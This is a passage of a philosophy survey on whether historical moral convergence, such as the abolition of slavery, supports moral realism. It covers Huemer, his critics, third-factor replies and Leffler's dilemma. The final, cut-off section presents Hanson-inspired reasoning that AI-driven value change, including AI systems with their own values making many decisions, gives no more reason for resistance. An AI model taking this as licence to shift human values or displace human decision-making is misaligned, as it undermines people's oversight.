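Culture changes much faster than genes, and Huemer agrees that most people today oppose slavery because somebody taught them to. He wants to know why cultures changed as they did. Historians can explain particular cases, such as Abraham Lincoln freeing slaves partly because it would help him win the Civil War. But slavery is now illegal everywhere, and few of the governments that banned it were in Lincoln's position.

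Huemer thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if separate social causes had pushed nearly every society in the same direction for centuries. If slavery ended because it stopped suiting economies once they industrialised, we still need other explanations for why women gained the vote, why torture declined, and why war came to seem less glorious.

His own explanation begins with a comparison to science. Early societies disagreed wildly about nature. The ancient Egyptians, for example, had a story in which the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture. Beliefs then became more complex, and societies that heard the evidence for modern theories tended to accept them. If there are moral truths that people can discover, we should expect the same early disagreement and slow convergence in ethics.

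On his account, moral progress can happen in small steps. He assumes that people can know some moral truths by reason alone, as they can in mathematics. Emotion, upbringing and self-interest usually distort their judgments, but some people are a little less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's mistakes. They rarely reject its whole outlook, because it is much easier to depart slightly from what everyone around you believes than to depart from it radically. John Locke argued in 1689 that the state should tolerate other religions, but not atheists, because he thought nobody could trust their oaths. Once Locke's position had become ordinary, reformers could see that it was wrong to exclude atheists.

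Huemer gives two reasons why reformers tend to win. They are more rational than their opponents, so they do better in arguments. They are also more likely to be writers, professors or political leaders, because the intelligence that helps them see moral errors also helps them get influential jobs.

If this is right, a person can know that slavery is wrong just by having grown up in a society that condemns it. In the same way, most of us know that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old without knowing how anyone worked it out, because we rely on a society that had a good method. But geologists can explain their method, and we can test it on rocks whose age we know in other ways. Nobody can test a moral reformer's intuition like this, against answers already established by other means.

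Huemer is a non-naturalist and accepts that moral facts cause nothing. He argues that slavery could still have ended because it was unjust, since an explanation can also work by making an event predictable. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time and slavery is unjust, people were likely to conclude that it is unjust, and people tend to abolish what they think is seriously unjust. This is a reasonable account of explanation, but his argument depends entirely on the premise that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. His evidence for that premise is that no other explanation of the trend toward liberal values is as good.

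### Were these separate trends at all?

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, offers another explanation. He accepts that there has been a trend but thinks it is less robust than Huemer suggests, and that a Western viewpoint and selective examples make it look neater than it was. He denies that the trends were independent, and several trends moving together would be a surprising coincidence only if they were.

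Some of these liberal movements influenced each other directly. Slavery was usually racist, so campaigns against slavery and racism overlapped. American movements for racial and sexual equality didn't always support each other, but they borrowed each other's language of rights. Decolonisation spread the idea that a people should govern itself, which helped democracy. Societies also influenced one another by example, bargaining and force. French revolutionaries had the American Revolution as a precedent, and many independence movements learned from India's. In 1948, 48 countries voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at the United Nations and none voted against it, but they had spent two years negotiating the text together.

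Huemer answers part of this well by pointing out that scientists influence each other too. Japan learned modern physics largely from Europe, but that doesn't make the agreement between Japanese and European physicists a coincidence or a mere fashion. The important question is why people accept an idea once it reaches them. Physicists accepted quantum mechanics because it predicted the results of experiments. Countries that signed human rights treaties may have been persuaded by the arguments, but some also wanted trade, aid or a better reputation.

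Hopster also argues that societies shared experiences and conditions. Many became richer, healthier, better educated and more commercial in the same period, and people who are poor and insecure may turn to violence more readily. Many countries learned at the same time, from two world wars and the Nazi regime in particular, what racism and aggression could lead to. For slavery, Hopster relies on Pleasants's argument that campaigners succeeded once wage labour offered an alternative. These shared causes make the common trend much less of a coincidence, but they don't explain every change on Huemer's list. Prussia, for example, abolished judicial torture in the 1750s, long before it industrialised.

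Hopster also argues that similar problems tend to produce similar norms. Many moral realists and antirealists think that moral norms help people cooperate. Industry and global trade made people of different races and religions deal with each other regularly, and norms of equal respect may have made this easier. We should therefore expect some convergence whether or not there are moral truths. This is the most speculative part of his explanation, because colonial empires also got people of different races to work together by force. He would need to explain why equality was the solution that lasted.

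In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer defends a broader version of this approach. He argues that cultural evolution explains moral progress and that realism can't account for it.

### Reversals, interest groups and old arguments

Hopster thinks that his explanation is better than Huemer's. One reason is that moral history includes reversals. Germany was among the best educated countries in the world when it adopted the Nazis' racial laws. A realist can say that the Nazis' biases were unusually strong, but a historian learns very little from this. Defeat, unemployment and propaganda explain more, and the same kinds of causes can explain moral improvements.

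Realists can accept that explanation of Nazism. Stalin's government suppressed genetics for years, and nobody concludes from this that genes are a matter of opinion. But realists who explain moral setbacks by politics and economics, and moral advances by insight, should have a reason for treating the two differently. There is such a reason in genetics, because Soviet biologists who ignored genes got worse crops. The equivalent in ethics is less clear.

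The timing is also awkward for Huemer. Like other realists, he has to explain why the old arguments against slavery persuaded so few people for so long. In his model, each generation of reformers takes a small step, so change should be fairly steady, but he himself says that it sped up greatly in the last two centuries.

Hopster adds that the people who brought about moral change don't much resemble scientists. They were mostly members of groups demanding better treatment for themselves, and opinion mostly changed as societies let more people take part in the debate. If moral truths were like difficult truths of mathematics, we might expect small groups of experts to have discovered them. Reformers who weren't acting for their own group may simply have been unusually willing to point out inconsistencies.

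This seems the weakest of his objections. Someone who has been enslaved may know better than any expert what slavery is like, and a realist can say that including such people makes moral inquiry more reliable. But Hopster is right that Huemer's account of clever and influential reformers leaves out most such people.

### Foragers, kings and a return to equality

Cofnas thinks liberal values are much older than Huemer supposes. On his account, our distant ancestors lived like chimpanzees, under a dominant male who took what he wanted. A couple hundred thousand years ago, weaker men began to join forces against anyone who tried to dominate them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy. Anthropologists have never recorded a group of nomadic foragers in which one adult man may give orders to another, and all such groups require hunters to share large game.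 Women usually had less say than men, though more than in most farming societies, and outsiders had almost no protection.

Farming ended this equality. A few dozen people can watch each other and gang up on a bully, but a population of thousands can't. In a study of six historical empires, Peter Turchin and Sergey Gavrilets found that each tenfold increase in population came with one more level of hierarchy. Farming societies could also feed soldiers, and they killed or absorbed the foragers around them. Hierarchy therefore spread even though most people were probably worse off under it.

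Cofnas argues that people have been trying to escape ever since, for much the same reason that foragers resisted their bullies: nobody likes being beaten, robbed or ordered about. This took a long time because a king with an army is much harder to overthrow than a bully with a club. But when ordinary people gained power, they tended to demand better treatment, first for themselves. The American revolutionaries declared that all men are created equal but kept their slaves. Others then copied them. An enslaved woman known as Bett heard a public reading of the new Massachusetts constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal, and successfully sued for her freedom. In France, Olympe de Gouges answered the Declaration of the Rights of Man with a declaration of the rights of woman. The revolutionaries later guillotined her and banned women's political clubs.

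Cofnas asks why the men who led these revolutions didn't apply human equality to everyone if they had discovered a truth about it. They seem to have been pursuing their own interests, and we have no more reason to credit the next group with moral insight. Huemer can answer that Locke was similarly inconsistent when he denied toleration to atheists, because people who accepted a small reform couldn't yet see the next one. But slaveholders gained a great deal by excluding slaves, whereas Locke, as far as we know, gained nothing by excluding atheists.

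Self-interest doesn't explain why powerful people sometimes gave way without a fight, so Cofnas also appeals to empathy. Most people feel some distress when they see others suffer, unless fear or hatred suppresses it, and men who lived with women and cared about them were likely to listen to some of their demands. Living in a safer society also makes people more sensitive to violence. Crowds once watched criminals being burned alive. Governments later hanged them in public, then in private, and many countries eventually stopped executions.

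He thinks explaining the decline in killing requires even less appeal to moral insight. People always wanted to avoid being murdered, and governments got better at preventing it. The American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, and nobody thinks Americans disapproved of murder less before then. War often continued because neither side could trust the other to stop. A Yanomamö warrior from the Amazon told an anthropologist that his people were tired of fighting but that their enemies were treacherous.

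Huemer shouldn't treat homicide figures as a measure of moral belief. Better policing can't be the whole explanation for the decline in Europe's homicide rate, because much of it came before there were professional police forces. But by then kings and courts had been taking over the punishment of killers for centuries.

Cofnas's best evidence is that the trend largely stops at national borders. Most countries now accept, at least in principle, that all their own citizens are equal, but no major politician proposes to share the country's wealth with foreigners according to need. The United States spends less than 1 per cent of its federal budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 survey 57 per cent of likely voters thought that was too much. This is what we would expect if people were demanding better treatment from their own rulers, but it is odd if they were discovering the moral equality of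 *persons*. Huemer says that favouring compatriots is a bias that people haven't yet overcome, and he notes that we no longer enslave foreigners. He may be right, but Cofnas's explanation predicts the pattern, while Huemer's is only compatible with it.

This history raises a further difficulty for Huemer. A scholar around AD 1000 who knew the history of every continent would have seen that the Egyptians, Chinese and Maya had all moved from equality to kings, nobles and servants, the Maya without any contact with the others. The scholar could have argued that so much independent convergence was too great a coincidence, and that people were discovering that hierarchy was right. We would answer that hierarchy spread because large armies beat small ones. We readily accept such a social explanation of a worldwide moral trend when we dislike the result.

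Cofnas still has to show that self-interest and empathy don't track moral truth. Colin Marshall and other realists think that empathy reveals how bad another person's suffering is. Cofnas argues that selection favoured empathy because it helped our ancestors to care for kin and exchange favours, and that realists have to show why it should nevertheless detect moral truths. This argument has the same strengths and weaknesses as Street's, and Vavova's objection applies to both.

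### Could morality be a matter of self-interest?

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts Cofnas's history but not his conclusion. He agrees that the history undermines Huemer's argument for non-natural moral facts, because if self-interest and empathy explain the whole trend, we don't need such facts to explain it. But some philosophers, from Thomas Hobbes onwards, have held a view Arvan calls enlightened self-interest realism, that moral truths just are truths about what it is rational for people to do, given their own ends. If this view is correct, people who demanded liberal treatment because it served their interests were responding to moral truths.

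Its defenders give different reasons why self-interest should lead to liberal values:

- David Gauthier argues that people who compete for scarce goods do better if they stick to terms that everyone could accept, and that only fair terms meet this condition.
- Arvan argues that none of us knows what our future will be like, and that people who break rules against lying, theft and violence often ruin their own lives. It is therefore prudent to avoid that risk and to treat others fairly.
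- Peter Vanderschraaf uses models in which people bargain repeatedly and learn from the results. The conventions they arrive at cluster around equal shares.

Arvan thinks these theories make testable predictions. If historians found that societies became liberal through one of these mechanisms, that would support the theory that predicted it. Like Railton, he argues that oppression is unstable in the long run.

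The appeal to the long run is the problem, because Egypt's kings ruled for about three thousand years and many slaveholders died rich, at home and in old age. Arvan admits that some tyrants and slaveholders may benefit from illiberal systems throughout their lives, and that this raises the question of whether moral requirements apply to everyone in all circumstances. Most people who call slavery wrong mean that it was wrong for those slaveholders too. A theory that can't support that judgment gives up much of what Huemer wanted to defend, even if it still uses the word "moral".

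Arvan's view is also probably not realism in the usual sense, because it makes moral truths depend on people's own ends, which is closer to constructivism. He uses a wider definition of realism, which requires only that moral claims are meant to state facts and that some of them are true. Even if historians confirmed every mechanism he describes, they would have shown that self-interest makes people liberal, which Cofnas already believes, but not that morality consists in self-interest.

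### How much does convergence prove?

Huemer, Hopster and Cofnas disagree mainly about how surprising the liberal trend would be if realism were false. We can state this with Bayes's rule. To keep things simple, suppose that there are only two options, liberal realism and antirealism. Then

odds of realism after learning of the trend = odds before × Pr(trend, if realism is true) / Pr(trend, if antirealism is true).

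The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The numbers below are invented.

| | Chance of the trend if liberal realism is true | Chance if antirealism is true | Ratio | Someone 50% confident in realism moves to | Someone 20% confident moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without realism, the trend needs a large coincidence | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% | 60% |
| Social causes make the trend likely anyway | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% | 23% |

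The worldwide spread of liberal values is strong evidence and should change many people's minds if Huemer is right about coincidences, but it should change hardly anyone's if Hopster and Cofnas are right about social causes.

The second row is slightly unfair to realists, because they can accept the social causes too. If those causes operate whether or not there are moral truths, and insight sometimes helps them along, the chance of the trend given realism should rise as well. If it rises to 0.75, the ratio is 1.5, and someone who started out 50 per cent confident in realism ends up 60 per cent confident. As long as insight only adds to the social causes, the ratio can't fall below 1. So social explanations can weaken Huemer's evidence, but they can't by themselves turn it into evidence for antirealism.

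Hopster's argument therefore depends on the details of the trend. The trend came late, long after people had heard the arguments. It sped up with industry and trade, reversed in several places, and weakens at national borders. If that pattern has a probability of 0.2 given liberal realism and 0.3 given antirealism, the ratio is 2/3, and someone who gave liberal realism a 50 per cent chance would lower it to 40. Nobody can measure these probabilities, but what we know about the social causes makes a ratio near 1 much easier to defend than a ratio of 6. Cofnas himself concludes only that convergence alone favours neither side.

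The table also compares antirealism with *liberal* realism. A realist who believed that the true morality was aristocratic would have expected a different trend, so the evidence supports Huemer's version of realism more than it supports realism as a whole. It doesn't favor Arvan or Cofnas over the other, because they expect the same history and disagree about what to call moral.

### One case at a time

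Someone could settle on a ratio and still not know whether to trust a particular belief, such as the belief that ending slavery was progress. Zhou (2024), in *Moral Progress and Grand Narrative Genealogy*, argues that sweeping histories are generally unsuited to judging particular beliefs. Zhou's dissertation, *Moral Progress, Judgments, and Genealogy* (2023), gives an earlier version of the argument and sets three requirements for a history meant to help us judge a belief. The history has to describe the causes and the steps between them in enough detail, fit the evidence, and let us tell whether the belief is credible. For example, learning which neurons fired in a detective's brain doesn't help us judge the detective's conclusion that a suspect is guilty, but learning that the detective reviewed all the clues makes us trust it, and learning that the detective had a grudge and tampered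 with the clues makes us distrust it.

Zhou argues that the evidence does not support Huemer's history. Huemer says that liberal reformers were more intelligent and less biased than their opponents, but nobody has shown that Locke was cleverer than the clergymen who argued against toleration. For most of history, the best educated and most influential people were nobles and priests, who were largely illiberal. If Huemer answers that Locke must have been more perceptive because he was right about toleration, he assumes what he set out to prove. Huemer might use the printing press to explain why the spread of liberal values accelerated so late, but Gutenberg's press came more than two centuries before the Enlightenment, and printers also published illiberal writers such as Machiavelli.

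Zhou's most useful example is a history by the philosopher Nicholas Smyth. Smyth argues that values opposed to domination spread once people paid more attention to their inner lives, had more money, tools and knowledge, and could travel and organise more easily. The history is detailed, and Zhou finds it fairly well supported. But the same conditions helped Europeans conquer other continents and develop theories that justified it. Since these conditions produced both anti-slavery movements and colonial racism, we can't use them to decide which of the two to trust.

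Zhou thinks this is a general problem, because a history of many beliefs at once has to leave out whatever is peculiar to each. A case study should instead record four things:

- the arguments and evidence that people on each side used;
- the concepts and background beliefs that made those arguments seem convincing;
- where each side got its information;
- what information each side suppressed or distorted.

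Zhou's discussion of American slavery builds on Elizabeth Anderson's account of why masters heard so few complaints from their slaves. Abolitionists could read Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, while several Southern states banned abolitionist writing. Many white Southerners also thought that slaves were stupid, although slavery had denied them an education. We can see from these facts, without a theory of world history, that abolitionists had much better information than slavery's defenders.

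This is good advice, but Zhou may be too critical of general explanations. If we learned that self-interest had produced most moral beliefs about labour, we would have a reason to look for it in the next case. A collection of case studies also wouldn't answer Huemer's question about why beliefs changed in the same direction in so many cases. The studies might support Huemer if careful historians kept finding that the liberal side was better informed.

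Case studies also check some beliefs better than others. They can show that slaveholders were wrong about whether slaves were content, because there were facts about this, which slaveholders ignored. But an abolitionist who concluded that slavery was wrong also had to believe that a slave's misery counts for as much as a master's. Douglass's readers could learn from him how miserable slaves were, but a slaveholder could have believed every word and still denied that their misery counted equally.

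## Third-factor explanations and beliefs that changed recently

Non-naturalist realists hold that a slave's misery really counts for as much as a master's, and that this truth had no causal effect on anyone. So they need to explain how people came to believe it correctly without being influenced by it. Many of them think their best option is a *third-factor explanation*, which explains the match between moral beliefs and moral truths by appeal to something responsible for both.

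A third-factor explanation accounts for the match between two things by citing something that explains both, as when two church clocks agree because the same person sets them. Klenk (2018), in *Third factor explanations and disagreement in metaethics*, describes how this works for moral beliefs. Suppose selection favoured people who valued whatever had a certain natural feature, such as helping them survive. Suppose also that things with this feature are good, a moral claim called a *bridge principle*. The feature then explains why people value these things and, given the principle, why they are right to. This relation between selection and moral truth does not require anyone to have detected a moral truth, so it differs from tracking, which Street had argued was the only relation realists could claim.

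### Survival, pleasure and rights

Enoch's *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010) uses the bridge principle that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection preserves traits that help creatures survive and reproduce, so it gave our ancestors values that favoured survival. If survival is usually good, many of those values were roughly correct. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), in a series of posts on the paper, explains that survival doesn't have to be good in itself. It might be good because it makes other good things possible, and an exceptionally evil creature's survival might even be bad.

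Enoch thinks he has only a weak correlation to explain, because no realist thinks our moral intuitions are infallible. Reasoning can then improve on these intuitions by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies. It may still seem lucky that selection favoured something good. Enoch replies that he has reduced many coincidences, one for each true moral belief, to a single one. He also doubts that selection could have favoured anything other than survival and reproduction.

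How much this helps depends on how many moral beliefs the single assumption supports. Feeding a hungry child and raiding a weaker village's grain store can both help people survive, and selection may have favoured an inclination to do both.

Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, assumes instead that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who feels it. Selection made us enjoy nourishing food, sex, social standing and our children's welfare, because people who enjoyed these things pursued them harder and left more offspring. We then came to judge that the things we enjoy are good. If pleasure is good for whoever feels it, selection made these things good for us by the same process that made us value them. If our ancestors had evolved to enjoy eating grass, eating grass would have been good for them, and they would have believed that it was. The possibility that evolution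 could have gone differently is therefore less of a problem for Skarsaune's version than for Enoch's.

Skarsaune doesn't claim to have proved the assumption. If it is false, then we are wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin or that army cooks should try to make the food tasty, and a large part of what we believe about value is also false. Realists would have to accept this, but so would everyone else. This argument cleverly avoids having to defend the assumption. It shows that realism doesn't make things any worse if we are wrong about pleasure and pain, but it can't reassure someone who has come to doubt that we are right.

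Street objected that pain can't support realism because its badness depends on our attitudes. Skarsaune answers that she conflates four different states: disliking a sensation, being moved to stop it, believing that one has a reason to stop it, and believing that it is bad. An animal that can't form beliefs about reasons can still be in pain, so pain requires neither belief. Disliking the sensation may well be necessary, but realists such as Derek Parfit claim only that value is independent of what people believe about value, not that it is independent of likes and dislikes. On their view, someone in agony who judges that the agony isn't bad is mistaken.

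The philosopher Erik Wielenberg's third factor is a set of mental abilities. Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* quotes his claim that "if rights exist at all, their presence is guaranteed by certain cognitive faculties". Richard Carrier, a critic, quotes a fuller version of this moral assumption, which says that any being that can reason, suffer, be happy, tell right from wrong, choose between them and set itself goals necessarily has certain rights, including rights to life and liberty. Selection gave us these abilities because they were useful. We need these abilities to think "I have rights", and if the assumption is true, anyone who has them has rights. The thought is then true whenever someone has it, rather like "I am capable of thinking".

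That is a strong result, but it covers only the belief that one has rights oneself. A person can have all these abilities and still be quite wrong about who else has rights.

### The charge of circularity

All three replies assume a moral claim, even though the debunker has just given us a reason to doubt our moral beliefs. Street objects that this begs the question. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, compares it to the reasoning of a patient whose optometrist tells him he may be colour-blind. The patient points to a chair and answers that it is blue and looks blue to him, so his colour vision must be fine.

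Epistemologists call one version of this mistake bootstrapping. Suppose a driver who has never tested her fuel gauge's accuracy looks at it every morning. On Monday it reads full, so she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right. After a month she has thirty successes and decides that the gauge is reliable, but she would have got the same result from a broken gauge. Some critics think third-factor replies have the same defect, because we use our moral beliefs to establish that evolution gave us true ones.

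Defenders answer that we can't explain the reliability of any way of forming beliefs without relying on some of the beliefs it gives us. We know that eyes work because we have used our eyes to study them. We expect induction to go on working because it has worked so far, which is an inductive argument. If this is acceptable for perception and induction, it seems unfair to forbid it in ethics.

The answer has some force, but perception has passed tests that it could have failed. The patient's colour reports might have contradicted everyone else's, or he might have misread the optometrist's charts. It is harder to see how a third-factor explanation could show that the person giving it is unreliable. Street's lion-like people, who approved of killing infants that weren't theirs, could say that selection favours spreading one's own genes, that spreading one's own genes is good, and that selection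 has therefore made them fairly reliable about morality. If creatures with almost any values can give this kind of explanation, the fact that we can give one isn't much evidence that our values are right.

On Skarsaune's account, pleasure explains both why we think a good meal is good and why it is. A further question is what explains why we believe the bridge principle itself, that pleasure is good, and are right about it. If nothing does, the account has explained our less basic beliefs by means of a basic one whose truth is still a coincidence. Enoch accepts one such coincidence. He says that an unexplained fact makes a theory less plausible without refuting it, and that realism may still be the most plausible theory.

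Whether third-factor replies succeed depends largely on what it takes for information to undermine a belief. In *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, Klenk (2017) argues that these replies could work only if this depends on facts the believer may be unaware of, such as whether the belief is reliable. He argues that realists don't succeed even then.

Vavova leaves open whether either side may use moral beliefs. If nobody may, debunkers again can't show that evolution led us into error. If we may, she argues, we can also use them to correct ourselves. Someone who is sure that pain is bad can notice that selection would have made her care less about a stranger's pain than about her own, and allow for that. Either way, we have no reason to think that we are hopelessly mistaken, but Vavova distinguishes this from having a reason to think that we are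 *not* mistaken. Third-factor explanations are meant to provide such a reason, and the circularity matters much more for that purpose.

### Does disagreement limit the reply?

*Debunking and Disagreement* (Tersman 2015) examines how moral disagreement bears on debunking arguments, and Klenk's paper on third factors sets out the resulting challenge for realists. A realist needs a reason to accept the bridge principle, and that reason has to come from the moral beliefs the realist is defending. These beliefs must be varied and substantial, because a handful of platitudes would support too many different principles. There must also be no *radical* disagreement about them, meaning disagreement that we can't attribute to bad reasoning, lack of imagination or mistranslation.

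Klenk rejects this challenge. He argues that realists decide which beliefs to defend and will choose a consistent set, so people who accept the whole set can't disagree about what is in it. This seems too easy, because the lion-like people could also choose a consistent set, and the disagreement that should worry them is with us. Klenk answers that if we had no rational way to choose between rival sets, we would lack moral knowledge with or without a debunking argument. That is true, but a realist who wants to show that our moral beliefs are reliable has to deal with the problem whether or not it comes from a debunking argument.

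In his other reply, he cites a study by Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues of ethnographic records from 60 societies. All 60 societies regarded helping kin, coordinating with others, fair exchange and settling conflicts peacefully as good. So there may be a fairly rich set of moral beliefs that hardly anyone disputes.

A Roman senator or a Jamaican planter could have agreed with everything on that list. The widely shared beliefs are largely the ones that haven't changed, and the belief that slavery is wrong isn't among them. Klenk has also discussed the view that debunking arguments work only by showing that people who could easily have existed would disagree with us. In the case of slavery, such people did exist, and they were the majority for most of recorded history.

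Perhaps the disagreement about slavery was never radical, since planters had an obvious bias and many people in Britain knew little about plantations. But Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, criticises the popular idea that ignorance of non-moral facts explains many false moral beliefs. For example, ignorance of what slaves go through can't explain why some Roman freedmen, who had been slaves themselves, bought slaves of their own, though self-interest may.

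### What could explain a change in two centuries?

People in 1900 had much the same evolved tastes and abilities as people in 1700, so a third factor made up of these can't explain why people accepted slavery in 1700 and condemned it in 1900.

The problem is worse than a gap in the explanation. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of people condemned slavery in 1700 and 95 per cent did in 1900, and that slavery is wrong. If we know only that someone from one of these two years, and we don't know which, formed an opinion of slavery with normal human faculties, the chance that the opinion is correct is

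(0.05 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.5.

A coin flip would do as well, and the figure would be much lower if we included earlier centuries. However well the third factor explains our beliefs about pain, it leaves nearly everything on this question to be explained by something that changed.

The bridge principles about survival and pleasure also don't imply that slavery is wrong without further premises. Slavery is compatible with the claim that survival is good, and Justinian's textbook for Roman law students made slavery look merciful with a similar thought. It derived *servus*, "slave", from *servare*, "to save", because generals sold their captives instead of killing them. Skarsaune's principle is about whether pleasure and pain are good or bad for the person who feels them. A planter could accept that whipping was bad for the slave, add that his own sugar profits gave him pleasure, and ask why the slave's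 pain gave him a reason to do anything. An abolitionist needs something closer to the claim that anyone's pain is a reason for everyone to prevent it, which Skarsaune distinguishes from this principle. Skarsaune also acknowledges not having discussed political and economic pressures on belief, which are most of what historians of abolition discuss.

Wielenberg's principle does better, because if the ability to reason, suffer and choose gives someone a right to liberty, slaves always had that right and slavery was always wrong. But masters had the same abilities, and these didn't lead them to recognise anyone's rights but their own.

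To cover the change, a third factor would have to do three things:

- make slavery wrong, according to some bridge principle;
- help to explain why people came to think it wrong;
- begin to have this effect, or have much more of it, in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

The abilities of the *slaves* are a plausible candidate for the third factor. Because slaves could reason, suffer and make plans, they escaped, rebelled, spoke at public meetings and wrote books. Cheap printing and organised campaigns then brought what they said to people who had never met a slave. If the same abilities give a person a right to liberty, then what made slavery wrong helped to persuade people that it was. This is close to the explanation of abolition that naturalist realists give, but a non-naturalist can use it too. The slaves' abilities cause the change in belief, and the bridge principle connects those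 abilities to a moral truth that causes nothing.

This seems to be the best third-factor explanation available for abolition. It fails, though, if most people came to condemn slavery for reasons that had nothing to do with what slaves were like. It also needs a more controversial assumption than the other explanations do. Hardly anyone has ever denied that pain is bad for the person in pain, but many people have denied that an African's ability to reason and suffer gave him the same right to liberty as an Englishman, and that view was a large part of what changed.

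A slaveholder could have based a rival third-factor explanation on a principle he found just as obvious. He might have argued that societies that keep order outlast those that don't, and so pass on beliefs that support order, such as the belief that slaves should obey. Since order is good, he would conclude, the process that produced this belief is fairly reliable. We reject this argument because we don't think order is good enough to justify slavery, and we are probably right. But then we are using our moral judgement about slavery to choose between third-factor explanations, so the one we choose can't also be independent evidence for that judgement.

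### The contingentist dilemma

Olof Leffler builds a new argument out of this difficulty in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*. The *contingentist dilemma* resembles Street's, but it replaces natural selection with social and psychological causes, and its only target is non-naturalist realism. Leffler argues as follows:

1. Contingent influences shape our moral attitudes to a significant extent.
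2. Either these influences have some relation to the moral facts, as non-naturalists conceive of them, or they have none.
3. If they have none, they have almost certainly put our attitudes off track.
4. If they do have one, they tend to give us knowledge of those facts, but this is unlikely to be so on any good explanation of moral progress.
5. Either way, we don't know the moral facts that non-naturalists believe in.
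6. If we don't know them, non-naturalism is false.
7. So non-naturalism is false.

An influence is *contingent*, in Leffler's sense, if it may affect our attitudes without making them reliably match these facts. Contingent influences affect our other beliefs too. Someone might grow up believing that the wind howling at midnight is a ghost, but they can go outside and check.

The case for premise 1 is that moral attitudes have changed too fast for evolution to explain. People pick up opinions from their own group and avoid those of rival groups, and they pass on falsehoods as easily as truths. Even reasoning can be contingent, since an egoist who also admires charity could become more consistent by ceasing to admire it. Leffler accepts that evolved dispositions are in the background, but thinks citing them to explain why people now support social democracy is about as informative as citing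 the Big Bang.

Premise 3 follows Street's reasoning about selection. If the causes of our attitudes had nothing to do with the moral facts, our attitudes would match those facts only by extraordinary luck.

To support premise 4, Leffler compares two kinds of explanation. Huemer's is that unusually perceptive reformers grasped moral truths by intuition and others learned from them. A rival explanation might be that trade between countries improved people's opinions of one another and so made them more peaceful. The rival doesn't require moral facts that have no effects, or a special way of knowing about them, and it fits better with the rest of social science. It also predicts more peace where trade grows, which we can test. Huemer's explanation doesn't predict when or where anyone will grasp a moral truth, and a reformer who grasps one may look and feel exactly like a reformer who has embraced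 an error.

Leffler says third-factor replies don't help here even if they work against Street. Humans are one species with one evolutionary history, so something about the species might correspond to morality. Culture isn't fixed in this way, and almost any moral view could become fashionable. He gives the same answer to realists who say moral insight is a by-product of our general ability to form true beliefs.

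### Does it succeed?

Leffler is right that Enoch's explanation doesn't extend to culture. Nobody has proposed a single factor that connects everything from folk tales to party politics with moral truth, and it is hard to imagine one.

But realists don't need one factor for all of culture. Almost any view about disease could become fashionable, and many did, but this doesn't make the belief in germs unreliable. Its reliability depends on how people came to hold it. Likewise, that culture could have spread nearly anything doesn't show that reading former slaves' books was a bad way to form a view of slavery. Leffler would reply that we can check for germs. Readers could also check whether slaves were able to reason and suffer, but not whether those abilities gave them rights. In the case of abolition, his argument applies only to the second question.

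His definition of "contingent" makes premise 1 ambiguous. If the premise means that the influences *could* lead people astray, it is plainly true, but the same is true of testimony and reasoning on every subject. If it means that the influences don't reliably lead to moral truth, anyone who accepts it has already accepted most of the conclusion.

Premise 4 is strong against Huemer, who says that people grasped moral truths and that this helps to explain progress. It is weaker against third-factor realists, who leave moral facts out of the causal history. They can accept the whole explanation about trade and add only that peace is better than war. Leffler has to add this too, because without it he has explained a change but not progress. Non-naturalists believe in an extra kind of fact, which may be a good reason to reject their view, but that reason doesn't depend on the history of moral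 change.

He also assumes that there has been some moral progress, which makes it hard to deny third-factor realists their bridge principles. If we may assume that abolition was an improvement, we can almost as easily assume that it was one because of what slaves could do and suffer. Premise 6 is also open to question, since Leffler grants that a non-naturalist could logically accept that we have no moral knowledge, though few would want to.

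Leffler thinks that several other theories escape the dilemma because they tie moral truth more closely to our attitudes or to things we can observe. He names three main groups:

- Naturalist realists can say that moral facts have effects, so that people may have abolished slavery partly because it was bad.
- Some constructivists, such as Kantians, hold that certain moral truths follow from any rational person's point of view.
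- Quasi-realist expressivists think that moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval, but that we can still properly call some of them true.

He doesn't extend this to theories on which there is no moral knowledge, or on which moral truth varies between people or cultures, because he thinks those theories can't explain moral progress. He leaves open whether Street's own constructivism has the same problem.

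These theories have the advantage of not having to explain how causally inert facts came to match our beliefs, but they still have to explain why the attitudes that prevailed are the right ones. A naturalist has to say which natural facts are the moral ones, and a slaveholder might choose facts about social order. A Kantian has to show that a rational slaveholder was committed to condemning slavery, not just that we are. An expressivist can sincerely say that slavery was wrong even when nearly everyone approved of it, but in saying so she expresses an attitude she might not have had if she had grown up in ancient Rome.

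## Is AI-driven value change more arbitrary than human value change?

A Roman who approved of slavery and a modern person who condemns it may both owe their attitudes to where and when they grew up. People in future centuries will owe theirs to conditions we can't foresee, and AI may be one of the most important. It could change what humans value, and AI systems with values of their own could come to make many of the world's decisions. In *AI is Acceleration*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that most of what worries people about AI should worry them about the future in general, and that AI might just bring that future sooner.

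His view suggests a *parity argument*:

1. Human values have changed a great deal, through causes that don't track moral truth.
2. So later people's values have no better claim to be right than earlier people's.
3. Changes that AI brings about would have causes of the same kind.
4. So these changes would be no more arbitrary than the changes humans have already been through.
5. So we have no more reason to resist them.

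A change in values is *arbitrary* here if its causes have no bearing on whether the new values are better. Hanson says little about moral truth, but he provides much of the history the argument needs and reaches a similar conclusion.

### A future without AI

In *To Imagine AI Imagine No AI* (2023), Hanson supposes that we prevent powerful AI forever, and that our descendants keep competing and growing richer for millions of years. He expects them to change radically. They would probably keep innovations that are useful almost everywhere, such as law, love and laughter, but their other attitudes would drift "without obvious limits". Later generations would also be richer and more capable than earlier ones, and would win most conflicts with them.

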